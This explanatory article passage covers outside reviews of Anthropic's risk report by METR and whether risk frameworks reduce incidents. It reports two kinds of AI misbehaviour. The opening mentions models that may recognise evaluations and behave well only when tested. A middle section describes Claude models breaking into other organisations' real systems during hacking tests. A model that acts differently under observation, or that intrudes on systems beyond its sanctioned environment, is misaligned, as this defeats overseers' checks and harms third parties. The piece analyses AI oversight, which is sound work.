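Anthropic's own list of limitations includes a possible common cause: models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a test could have passed both last year's tests and this year's.

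Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes its review. This may catch reasoning errors, but it is not an outside check because Claude belongs to the family of models being assessed.

### What the reviewers could see and publish

METR described its October review as "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence but had to rely on the company for that evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept their conclusions.

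If a developer can veto the publication of reviews it commissions, readers have less reason to trust the favourable ones, even if the developer never uses the veto. It could commission ten reviews and block the three worst, and readers would see seven favourable ones without knowing the others existed. A company that wants people to believe a good review is therefore better off without the veto.

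The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, had better terms. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already taken part in METR's pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results.

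In the November review, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. These findings are compatible because a warning threshold should be well below the point of danger. If the retailer tolerates $2,000 of fraud a year and sets an alarm at $1,500, two people can agree that this year's losses are bearable and still disagree about whether the alarm should have gone off.

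Such disagreements have practical effects because reaching a threshold triggers work. Anthropic also sets the threshold itself, and lists an update to it among the policy changes since its previous report. Updating a threshold can be reasonable when the technology changes, just as the retailer's board may raise the $30 limit on refunds, but a reader comparing two reports then has to check whether the model, the evidence or the threshold has changed.

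### An incident that turned up during preparation

Preparing for an outside review helped Anthropic find an incident that its own search had missed. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access. To save time, the company had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, the outside reviewer, and the missing set contained a fourth incident, from January.

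Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This supports the count of four, though an AI system did much of the checking.

All four incidents happened because a misconfiguration connected tests built by an outside partner to the internet, although Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation. The risk came in through a supplier, as it would with the retailer's shipping tool. The retailer could get part of the same benefit cheaply by asking an outsider to review its agent and having its own staff collect the logs first. Its staff could then discover any missing logs before the retailer pays for the review.

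### Whether frameworks reduce incidents

Neither the bank framework nor METR's reviews show whether organisations that use a framework have fewer or smaller incidents, because neither compares them with similar organisations that don't. The OCC's document gives examiners things to consider, and METR assessed whether one company's rating was justified.

Simply counting reported incidents could give the wrong answer, because a good process also finds more of them. Anthropic's count rose from three to four when it prepared for a review, although nothing new had gone wrong. The effect could easily reverse a comparison:

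| | Companies with a framework | Companies without one |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 12 | 20 |
| Share that the companies notice | 75% | 40% |
| Reported incidents | 9 | 8 |

In this invented case, the framework prevents 40% of incidents, yet the companies that use it report more of them. Company size could also distort the result, because large companies are more likely to adopt a framework and also run more AI systems and attract more attackers. The bias could also go the other way, since a company careful enough to adopt a framework might have had few incidents anyway.

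Serious incidents are also rare, so a study would have to be large. The retailer estimates a roughly 5% chance per year of a successful attack through the shipping tool. To detect a framework halving this to 2.5%, researchers would need to observe about 900 companies with the framework and 900 without it for a year (assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect). They would also have to persuade all 1,800 to report their incidents honestly.

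Narrower questions, such as whether particular controls work, are easier to answer. A chain of shops could introduce a new set of controls in a randomly chosen half of its branches, and in the rest six months later. During those six months, it could send the same hostile test messages to the AI agents in both groups and compare the results, which would not depend on how well companies notice real attacks. This would show whether the controls work against those messages. To judge whether the meetings, registers and sign-offs around the controls were worth the money, the chain would also need to record which controls it would have chosen without those procedures.
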